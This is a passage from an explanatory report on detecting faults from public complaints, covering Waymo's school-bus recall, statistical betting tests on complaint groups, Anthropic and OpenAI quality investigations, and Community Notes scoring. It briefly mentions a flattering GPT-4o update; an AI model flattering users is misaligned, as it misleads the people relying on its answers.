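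Waymo says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its own field monitoring identified the event of 22 September. The cars had a feature meant to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software could calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and should move. Engineers identified this cause in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November.

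The engineers might therefore have found the fault without the public's help. The district's recordings were more useful for testing the fix. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer, who wrote that five passings occurred after Waymo's letter of reassurance on 5 November. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain a passing on 1 December. The district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the bus in that case had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute.

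On 20 November the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. By then the district had counted 19 times when a Waymo car passed one of its school buses, an average of 1.5 a week, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Waymo refused, and the district had no power to remove the cars from its streets, even though it could document the danger.

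NHTSA had more influence. Four days after the district's request, the head of its defects office emailed Waymo, citing the 19 incidents and asking whether the company had stopped driving at those times, had a fix or planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The timing suggests that the district's evidence contributed, but Waymo's chronology mentions neither the district's letter nor the email. Waymo's safety chief said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Michigan Public, 2025).

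Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall. The filing put the fault and the remedy on public record, where NHTSA could later compare the remedy with how the cars behaved afterward.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan mistakenly answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles during the same stop.

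Here a person made the car less safe. The car had correctly stopped, but one wrong answer was enough to start it moving. Waiting a little longer for a school bus only delays the trip slightly, while driving past one may kill a child. The car should therefore need much stronger evidence to proceed than to stay stopped, perhaps agreement between two agents or a sign that the bus has started to move. The bus driver knew the correct answer but had no way to give it.

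*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January (Education Week, 2026). In November NHTSA began a separate inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles were involved.

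Waymo says it has not received a school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is less likely to be cited if the bus it passes has no camera.

### What regulators hear from the public

Vehicle regulators have traditionally learned about defects from owners, who drive the same car every day and can describe what goes wrong. Waymo owned every car in its 2025 recall, so there were no other owners to notify or to file complaints. A passenger may spend 15 minutes in a car and never ride in it again, and is unlikely to know its software version or whether it behaved the same way on the previous trip.

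NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes, and such reports contributed to a 2024 NHTSA investigation of Waymo. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo filed its required report five days after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. But a car that drives past a bus without hitting anyone may not trigger this requirement, so reports from bystanders are especially valuable for near misses. According to Maxwell, Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses too, but the bill failed to advance.

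California has several ways to collect evidence about driverless cars, each with a different purpose. Under rules adopted in 2026, police can issue citations to the companies that operate the cars. A citation is an official record of what an officer observed, with a date and place, and is easier to investigate than a social media post. The state's Public Utilities Commission requires robotaxi companies to submit an updated safety plan when they materially change how they protect passengers. According to Waymo's filing, anyone can respond to or protest the update within 20 days. People can use this process to argue for a better alarm button, but a passenger needs another way to report that their car has just driven through a work zone.

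The school-bus case is good evidence that public footage can start a federal investigation, and that a school district can influence one already open. It doesn't show that private complaints from passengers have the same effect. A television station could broadcast the Atlanta video to thousands of people, and the Austin district had its own lawyers, police force and cameras. A passenger who fills in a feedback form has none of these advantages, and people outside the company may never see the report.

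NHTSA can ask to see such reports once it has opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to give separate counts of the consumer complaints, field reports and citations it had received about school buses over the previous three years. For each incident, Waymo also had to explain how it first learned of it and which reporting channel any complainant had used. Failing to answer could cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day. If a regulator published the totals, outsiders could compare what passengers and bystanders reported with what Waymo's own monitoring found, and see which source detected a problem first.

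## Finding a fault in many reports

In July 2026 the technology columnist Grush (2026) complained in *I used to love Claude* that the chatbot had become "increasingly difficult to work with" over the previous few weeks. Grush wrote that it often took innocent questions for sinister ones, and that people on Reddit seemed to be having similar trouble. An engineer could not tell from the column whether an update had made the model too suspicious, whether Grush had started asking different questions, or whether the model had always behaved this way.

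Popular products attract complaints like this every week, even when the operator changes nothing, so the operator has to work out when the complaints point to a new fault.

### Counting complaints over time

The simplest method is to compare the number of complaints with the usual number. Downdetector counts reports in 15-minute intervals and declares a failure when the count rises rapidly above a baseline, according to *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021).

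The baseline has to change with the time of day, because people report more faults when more of them are awake. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) split such counts into a long-term trend, a repeating pattern and a remainder, and looked for sudden jumps in the remainder. They compared the results with failures the operators had announced. User reports coincided with four of the five major failures at GitHub, a site that hosts software code, and two of the four at Amazon's cloud service. Many minor failures had no matching user reports.

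Even a major failure may produce no reports at first. GitHub began investigating one at 4:06 a.m. UTC on 13 July 2020, when it was early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States. Users reported it only later that morning.

The number of reports is also an unreliable guide to how serious a fault is. *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied a year of feedback, about 50 million items, on six services run by WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. More severe faults generally drew more reports, but one fault in the second most severe of five categories drew only 15, while one in the least severe category drew 10,500. Angry messages were no more likely than calm ones to concern a severe fault, except on the games service.

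Much of the feedback wasn't about faults. One user wanted to change a user ID because it contained an ex-girlfriend's name. The share of messages that reported a fault ranged from 11% on WeChat's workplace service to 67% on its main app. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the main app's share was higher because users had to click through several menus before they could write anything, which discouraged idle messages. The menus probably also discouraged some people who had found a fault.

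Software can filter and group user reports. *iFeedback* (2019) describes a tool that searches feedback for faults in real time. These include faults in the user interface and in other companies' systems, which an operator's monitoring of its own servers often misses. *Emerging app issue identification from user feedback* (2019) presents a similar tool, DIVER, which found 18 new problems in WeChat's apps in one month.

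AI services have depended on people to detect faults more than other online services have. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Human reports were also less often false alarms (6.6%, compared with 11.0% for monitors). People detected a larger share in AI services partly because a server can return a useless answer without any technical error, and a monitor that looks for errors will not detect it. Microsoft's monitoring may have improved since, because nearly half of these AI services were still in development or preview.

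The problem persists, though. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system that kept passing its 4,286 automated tests during most of the silent failures its developers later catalogued. The best way to find those failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would. This comparison is somewhat biased against the tests, because the catalogue consists largely of failures they had missed.

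### Comparing groups of users

A count of all complaints can hide a fault that affects only a few people. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that also accounts for who is complaining. If a group makes up 10% of a product's users but sends half the reports, the product may be failing that group in particular.

The test checks whether a group's share of the reports exceeds β times its share of the users, where β is a number the analyst chooses. With β = 2, it checks for groups that send more than twice as many reports as expected for their size.

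Each group has a score, which starts at zero. After every report, the analyst updates it:

new score = old score + ln(1 + λ × (x − β × group's share of users))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't. The *bet*, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far one report can move the score. The alarm sounds when any group's score reaches:

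ln(number of groups ÷ α)

The analyst also chooses α, which is the highest acceptable chance of ever flagging any group by mistake.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, β is 2 and the bet is fixed at 0.4. Each report from the group adds ln(1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.278 to its score, and each report from anyone else subtracts 0.083. If the analyst watches 29 groups and sets α at 0.1, the alarm sounds when a group's score reaches ln(290) = 5.67.

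| Group's share of reports | Average change in score per report | Reports needed to reach 5.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.011 | The score tends to fall |
| 30% | +0.025 | About 228 |
| 40% | +0.061 | About 93 |
| 50% | +0.097 | About 58 |

Watching more groups delays detection only a little, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 1,000 groups instead of 29, the threshold rises to 9.21, and a group that sends half of the reports reaches it after about 95 reports instead of 58.

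A fixed bet is simple, but no single value works well for every size of excess. At 0.4, the score tends to fall if the group's share of reports is 22%, although that is more than twice its share of users. A bet of 1 would flag the group with half of the reports after about 31 reports, but would be worse at detecting a small excess. Dai and colleagues therefore start with a bet of zero and adjust it after every report. They raise it when the report comes from the group and lower it when it doesn't, but never below zero.

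### Why the analyst can check after every report

Repeated checking makes many statistical tests unreliable. If an analyst runs an ordinary test with a 5% chance of error after every report, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and over a long enough period a false alarm becomes almost certain.

The betting test avoids this problem. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. With the numbers above, the gambler's money grows by 32% when it does and shrinks by 8% when it doesn't. If the group really sends 20% of the reports, exactly twice its share of users, the gambler's average result is:

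0.2 × 1.32 + 0.8 × 0.92 = 1

The gambler breaks even on average, and loses if the group's share is any lower. The score is the logarithm of the gambler's money, so a score of 5.67 means the gambler has turned £1 into £290.

A gambler can't beat a fair game by choosing when to stop. Ville's inequality, a mathematical result from 1939, limits the chance that the money reaches £290 to 1 in 290, however long the game lasts. With 29 groups, the chance of ever flagging one by mistake is at most 29 in 290, or 10%. The analyst can look as often as they like, provided they choose each bet before seeing the next report.

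They also have to choose the groups fairly. Someone who adds "Canadians" to the test after noticing a cluster of complaints from Canada should score that group only on later reports, because the earlier ones prompted the suspicion.

### Heart inflammation after vaccination

Dai and colleagues tried the test on American vaccine reports from VAERS. They took reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination and replayed them in the order they arrived in 2021. The 29 groups were combinations of age and sex, and they set α at 0.1.

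With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Requiring a threefold excess delayed the first alarm only until the 80th report, on 5 April. Later studies confirmed that the vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis most in young men.

This is a good result, but the researchers knew in hindsight to look at myocarditis. An analyst in early 2021 would have needed doctors' accounts of individual cases to suggest it. The researchers also had to estimate each group's share of vaccinated people by assuming that men made up the same proportion at every age. The result also depended on the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

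In a second experiment, the researchers simulated complaints from people whom three large American lenders had refused mortgages, and looked for groups in which applicants with manageable debts were refused unusually often. This was harder because there were 115 groups and the differences between them were smaller. When applicants with healthier finances complained more, the test needed an average of 638 reports with β = 1.2 and more than 16,000 with β = 1.8. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it if the alarm sounds quickly, which is statistically valid because the analyst can reuse the same reports.

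### Groups that report more readily

More reports from one group don't prove that the group suffered more harm. Young men might report heart problems more readily than other people, just as some New York neighbourhoods report damaged trees sooner than others.

The test can allow for this if the analyst can set a limit on the difference. A group's excess of reports is the product of two things: how much more often its members suffer harm, and how many more reports they make for each case of harm. Dividing by the second gives the first:

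relative risk = excess of reports ÷ excess of reporting

If a group sends at least 1.75 times as many reports as expected for its size, and at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per case, its risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

The analyst can't get the 1.25 from the reports themselves and needs another source, such as a survey or a study that counts unreported cases. If a group might report three times as readily as the average, a twofold excess of reports is no evidence of extra harm. The opposite error is easier to overlook. A group that suffers twice as much harm but reports it half as readily will send the expected number of reports, and the test will probably never flag it. The reasons for silence described earlier, such as not knowing that a product is at fault, can therefore make a dangerous product look safe for the people it harms most.

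Some reports also come from people who have suffered no harm. Dai and colleagues give a second formula for this case. Let t be the group's hit rate and f its false alarm rate, both divided by the average reporting rate of the whole population. If t is greater than f and the group's excess of reports is at least β, then:

share of the group harmed ≥ (β − f) ÷ (t − f)

With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half of the group has suffered harm. But if f were 1.5, the formula would guarantee nothing, because false reports alone could explain the excess. In the vaccine test, the researchers chose β = 2 because they assumed that no group's false alarm rate was more than twice the average reporting rate.

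### What publicity does to the test

Publicity can change who reports harm without changing who suffers it. If a newspaper says that a vaccine may damage young men's hearts, more young men will see a doctor about chest pain, and more of their doctors will suspect the vaccine. The same number of heart problems will produce more reports. Some men whose chest pain has another cause will also report it, so both the hit rate and the false alarm rate will rise for young men. A limit of 1.25 that was reasonable before the article may be far too low a week later.

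The gambler's game also stops being fair. The guarantee requires each new report to have at most a 20% chance of coming from the group, whatever reports came before it. When a popular post on a Linux forum tells readers how to complain about a chatbot, that chance might jump to 80% for an afternoon, even if the chatbot works as well on Linux as anywhere else. The score would then reach the threshold within about 30 reports.

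Publicity can also hide a real fault. Suppose a group with 10% of the users sends 50 of the first 100 reports. After the story reaches the news, users in general send 400 more, 40 of them from the group. The group's share of all reports falls to 18% (90 of 500), below the test's 20% threshold.

Analysts can limit the damage by separately scoring the reports that arrived before the story and counting each person only once. They can also look for details that the story didn't mention. An operator has an advantage over a vaccine regulator, because its records may show whether the person complaining ever used the faulty feature.

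When a fault affects everybody equally, as the flattering GPT-4o update seemed to, every group's share of the reports stays the same, however the groups are chosen. The operator then has to rely on the total number of reports.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

The groups in this test don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, to find badly made batches. An AI company could similarly group reports by software version, server or setting.

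This would have been useful to Anthropic in August 2025. On 5 August, a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4, one of the company's models, to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other came from the compiler, the program that prepares code to run on Google's AI chips, and could make a model skip the most likely next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

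Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic says the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation. The company opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

The complaints also seemed to contradict one another. Some people had a terrible experience while others noticed nothing, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August but did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change.

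Rough arithmetic shows why the fault was so hard to notice in the first three weeks. Suppose a misdirected request is ten times as likely to cause a complaint as a normal one. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, total complaints rise by about 7%, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary busy week. At 16%, complaints reach about 2.4 times the usual number, which is hard to miss.

Now suppose every complaint is tagged with the servers that handled the request. The misdirected requests make up 0.8% of the traffic but about 7.5% of the complaints. With the same settings as before (β = 2, a bet of 0.4 and 29 groups), the alarm would sound after about 300 complaints. A service with millions of users might receive that many in a few days, long before the bug reached its peak.

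The bug that inserted foreign characters needed a different approach, counting complaints about specific symptoms separately. Hardly anyone complains about Thai words in an English answer when nothing is wrong, so even a handful of such complaints is strong evidence of a fault. With separate counts, an operator can notice them while the total number of complaints is still normal. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

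The compiler bug was the hardest to reproduce. The same request could work once and fail the next time, and the result could change when engineers turned on debugging tools, so a user's example might have worked when an engineer tried it. Reports still helped, because complaints about an older model, Opus 3, matched the bug's symptoms, and Anthropic reversed the change for that model on 12 September.

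### Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code had a similar overlap of changes in March and April 2026. The lower default for reasoning, described earlier, lasted from 4 March to 7 April, and the bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning after an idle hour lasted from 26 March to 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic made a third change, adding an instruction that limited the text between Claude's actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

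Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the word limits. During the investigation, engineers removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so Anthropic again saw what looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Its staff couldn't reproduce the idle-session bug at first. Many of them used internal versions of the program, on which the company was running a separate experiment. Another change, to the way the program displayed Claude's reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tried the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

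The idle-session bug also produced two kinds of complaint. Some users said Claude had become forgetful and repetitive, while others said their usage allowance was running out too quickly. Anthropic believes both had the same cause, because deleting the reasoning also prevented the system from reusing work it had already stored. Software that grouped complaints by their wording would probably have separated them, but a tag showing that the session had been idle for an hour would have linked them.

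But an operator has to think of recording such a detail before needing it. A practical rule is to create a new group for every change the operator ships, containing the users or sessions affected. The threshold rises so slowly with the number of groups that an operator can monitor hundreds of them, and an alarm in one would immediately give the operator a likely change to reverse.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, did some of this work from outside the company. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 of Claude's actions, and found that the program had shifted from researching code first towards editing it immediately. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her analysis, but the symptoms closely fit the three causes. An audit like this is much stronger evidence than a remark that Claude feels worse, because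 it compares the program's behaviour before and after a date.

Better code reviews might also stop some of these bugs from reaching users. When Anthropic later gave a newer model, Opus 4.7, the faulty code change and the other code it needed for context, the model found the idle-session bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### The Codex investigation

OpenAI received a similar wave of complaints about Codex, its coding agent, after launching a new model on 15 September 2025. Staff had not noticed a problem in their own use of the product, and its main statistics showed none, but the company assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), published on 31 October, reports that the Codex team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

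They did find several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A bug made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could cause trouble if something interrupted it halfway.

Part of the change came from how people used the product. When a conversation becomes too long, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions relied on these summaries, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell as a session accumulated more of them. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools. Someone could therefore get worse results in October than in September without any change to the model.

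Complaints about speed were similarly misleading. Codex had become faster on average, but in a few of the reported conversations it was retrying failed tasks and waiting longer each time, so those users were right that their tasks took too long.

The investigation shows that an operator can receive much the same complaints whether the cause is one serious bug, several minor ones or a change in customers' habits. It doesn't prove that the complaints were exaggerated, since several small faults can add up to a noticeable decline for an unlucky user, and the engineers may have missed something.

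### What the investigators needed

Each investigation would have gone faster with information that the original complaints rarely contained.

| Investigation | Most useful tags on each report | What they would have separated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August–September 2025 | Model, server and type of chip | Three bugs that affected different combinations of models and servers |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Version, reasoning setting and time spent idle | Three product changes with overlapping dates |
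| Codex, October 2025 | Hardware, number of summaries and connected tools | Small faults from changes in use |

Users shouldn't have to supply these tags, since the program can attach them automatically. OpenAI did this during its investigation by rebuilding the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. If the tags had been there in September, the engineers could have started comparing hardware in the first week of complaints. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers, and doing the same would have helped Anthropic find the idle-session bug.

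Outsiders can check whether some models have changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method of repeatedly requesting a single word from a model and recording the probabilities it gives to possible answers. The researchers monitored 189 models and services every hour for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes. At one OpenAI model's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year. Such a check can show that something changed on the day complaints began, but not that it changed for the worse. It would also have missed the Claude Code faults of 2026, which were in the program around the model and did not affect direct access to it.

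Reproducible examples are the next most useful thing. An engineer who can make the fault happen can switch off recent changes one at a time until it stops. But a fault that depends on a long conversation is hard to reproduce from a description, so the engineer usually needs the conversation itself.

Privacy rules rightly limit engineers' access to users' conversations with chatbots. These may contain medical details or a company's unpublished code, and users did not expect an engineer to read them. Anthropic accepts that this protection slows investigations, and relies on users to send in conversations through its feedback buttons and commands. It has promised tools that will help engineers study these reports without weakening users' privacy.

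Asking for permission is sensible, but a lawyer or a hospital may be unable to share a conversation even when they want the fault fixed, so faults that mainly affect confidential work will take longer to find. Operators can reduce this delay by letting people send a report with its tags but without the conversation. That would be enough for the betting test, which uses only the group each report belongs to.

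Developers could also give users a program that examines the conversation on their own computer and sends back only a summary of the fault. If a language model examines the conversation, somebody has to check its work. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a system whose developers had a language model review its output every day. The reviewer found real faults, including two in itself. One of its own bugs made it report that some text had been cut short when it hadn't.

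## Community Notes and agreement between opponents

Counting complaints works poorly when people disagree about whether anything is wrong. If a politician posts a claim about an election, opponents may complain about it and supporters may defend it, whether or not it is true. X, formerly Twitter, tries to avoid this problem with Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. X publishes a correction only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Ranking items by this kind of agreement instead of by number of votes is called *bridging*.

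The failures here are misleading posts, including AI-generated pictures and videos, that X's software ranked highly enough for people to see and its moderation has not removed. A reader may recognise that a video comes from a different war, or that a photograph of a crowd is synthetic, when the software has detected only that the post is popular. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Human writers tagged 13.3% of their notes as being about manipulated media, while automated writers, which X now also allows, tagged 39.4%.

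### From proposal to publication

A note is usually one or two sentences with a link to a source. Other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings". The software recalculates the scores every hour and can change the status to "helpful" or "not helpful". In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be marked "helpful" and five to be marked "not helpful".

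According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note that passes waits another 30 to 60 minutes before it appears under the post. Its status can still change until the note is two weeks old, when X locks it permanently.

The label "needs more ratings" is a little misleading, because some notes with this label already have dozens of ratings. Most of those ratings are favourable, but nearly all the support comes from one side. R Street explains that X holds these notes back rather than rejecting them because people on the other side might still come to support them.

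### How the algorithm measures agreement

The main scoring model tries to predict every rating that every contributor has given:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The *overall mean* is how favourable ratings are in general.
- The *rater intercept* is how generous this person is compared with other raters.
- The *note intercept* is how helpful people find this note once the model has allowed for everything else.
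- The *rater factor* is the person's position on a scale of viewpoints.
- The *note factor* is the end of that scale to which the note appeals, and how strongly.

The software finds the set of values that best predicts all the ratings at once, without labels for who is on the left or the right. A scale emerges because some people consistently like the notes that others dislike.

The model predicts a good rating when a rater and a note are on the same side, because the product of their factors is positive, and a bad rating when they are on opposite sides, because the product is negative. When people on both sides rate the note as helpful, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so fitting the model raises the note's intercept.

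The model also penalizes large values, and the penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (0.03). When a factor and an intercept could both explain the same ratings, using the factor therefore incurs a smaller penalty. As a result, according to *Community Notes by X*, an explanation of the algorithm, the model attributes as much as it can to ideology, and the intercepts contain what is left over.

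The heavier penalty also protects against publishing a note based on too few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as giving each note roughly nine imaginary ratings that show no helpfulness. The running score for reporters, described earlier, used imaginary reports for the same reason.

To be published, a note must have an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further checks. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by X staff, also gives the 0.40 threshold.

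Suppose two notes each receive 20 ratings. The overall mean is 0.2, all the raters are equally generous, and raters on the left have a factor of +1 while those on the right have −1. Real factors are usually closer to zero, but these make the arithmetic easier.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the left | 16 helpful | 8 helpful, 2 not helpful |
| Ratings from the right | 4 not helpful | 8 helpful, 2 not helpful |
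| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Intercept and factor without penalties | 0.30 and 0.50 | 0.60 and 0 |
| Intercept and factor with penalties | 0.20 and 0.51 | 0.41 and 0 |
| Result | Not published | Published |

After subtracting the overall mean, note A scores 0.8 on the left and −0.2 on the right. Without penalties, its intercept is the midpoint of these scores (0.3) and its factor is half the distance between them (0.5). Note B scores 0.6 on both sides, so its intercept is 0.6 and its factor is zero. The nine imaginary ratings then reduce note B's intercept to 0.6 × 20 ÷ 29, or about 0.41, which is just enough to meet the threshold.

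If note B had only ten ratings in the same proportions, its intercept would be 0.32 and nobody would see it; it needs about 18 ratings to be shown. Laprevotte points out that, under this formula, a mildly favourable rating can count against a note. If a 21st person rated note B "somewhat helpful", its intercept would fall from 0.414 to 0.410, because the extra rating is above the overall mean, but by less than the threshold requires.

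Agreement between opponents is stronger evidence than the same number of votes from one side, for the same reason that a pedestrian across the road was a better second witness to the puddle. Party loyalty can lead a whole camp into the same mistake, but it can't easily explain why the other camp agrees. The two camps are still not fully independent, since both may believe the same popular myth. And raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is slightly different from whether it is true.

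### Few notes appear, and most appear late

X published 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The share has since risen slightly, to 10.7% of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256) in Laprevotte's data.

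The delay includes the time it takes someone to write a note and the time it takes others to rate it. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which studied about 30,000 notes on health, found a median of 10.4 hours between a misleading post and its first note, and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. R Street's more recent median for the rating stage is about six hours, but the slowest tenth of notes took around 45 hours or longer.

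*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.4% of the misleading posts it studied had a reply disputing or checking the facts before anyone wrote a note. But such replies are common on other posts too. Within two hours, 99.3% of posts that later displayed a note had at least one, as did 79.4% of posts for which nobody wrote or requested a note. If those other posts were accurate, the presence of at least one such reply would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25 as evidence that a post is misleading. The number of these replies is more informative. By the time a first note typically appears, the median was 15.5 on posts that later displayed a note and four on the others.

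The crowd reacts quickly, but writing a note and collecting enough ratings from both sides is slow. A simulation by Truong and colleagues suggests that a shortage of ratings keeps many helpful notes from being published. When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it consistently left more than 40% unpublished, even though every rater was honest.

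Real raters are in short supply too. X had about 1.3 million contributors by November 2025, but the number of active contributors had hardly changed in two years, according to ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). Raters also tend to stop rating a note within days. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every check except the intercept threshold, and found that 34% would pass that too if they received more ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 69% got no further ratings from established raters after the third day.

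### Two ways to publish sooner

X added a second scoring model, the Gaussian scorer, in November 2025. It can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them.

Laprevotte instead proposes publishing notes by precedent. X has published many thousands of notes, and the ratings each had when it passed are public. If a new note has stronger support than several of those, X has already accepted weaker evidence and has little reason to wait.

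The rule compares notes on eight measures, four for each side of the viewpoint scale: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong views. A new note has to satisfy four conditions:

1. It is at least as good as five previously published notes on all eight measures.
2. No note that raters rejected is at least as good as it on all eight.
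3. Its total support is worth at least about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass if one more person opposed it as strongly as possible.

Laprevotte replayed the 857,256 notes to see what the rule would have done. The rule would have published 75% of the notes that X published, a median of 0.9 hours earlier, and 35,945 that X did not. Together, the two systems would have published 39% more notes than X alone.

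Laprevotte checked the quality of the additions using ratings from contributors who had been shown notes at random by X, since people who choose what to rate may have a grudge. These contributors rated the additions as helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes. Without the fourth condition, the rule would have added 139,019 notes, and the share of helpful ratings would have fallen to 82.7%.

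This is a promising result, but a replay can't show how people would have rated a note after seeing it in public. About a third of the early additions no longer met the conditions by the time their status would have locked, so X would have to keep checking them. The rule would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to promote a note. Laprevotte also loosened an imitation of the Gaussian scorer to publish more notes. The notes that only this looser scorer added were slightly better than those that only the precedent rule added, so X might get much of the benefit by adjusting a model it already has.

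### What a published note achieves

Notes that appear are usually accurate, at least on medical subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. This may not hold for politics, where there are fewer agreed sources to check notes against.

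Notes also slow the spread of the posts they correct. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, cite one estimate that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears and another that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The second study also found that the odds of the author deleting the post roughly doubled.

Publication delays remove most of this benefit. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, reports that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience before its note appears. If reposts follow the same pattern, cutting the remaining 20% by 46% prevents only about 9% of all reposts. Publishing the same note when the post had reached half its audience would prevent 23%.

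X could also contact people who have already seen the post. In July 2026, Elon Musk said that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*).

Corrections don't seem to change users' later posting much. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 29,049 misleading posts that displayed a note with 28,886 similar posts whose notes never appeared, and found that corrected users did not go on to post detectably fewer misleading claims. A note therefore corrects only one post, and X has to detect the same user's next misleading post separately.

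### Meta's version

Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, describes a similar rule, in which contributors who have disagreed in the past must agree that a note is helpful. A contributor's first ten ratings do not count. The author of a post can ask for another review by different contributors, but the note stays up in the meantime.

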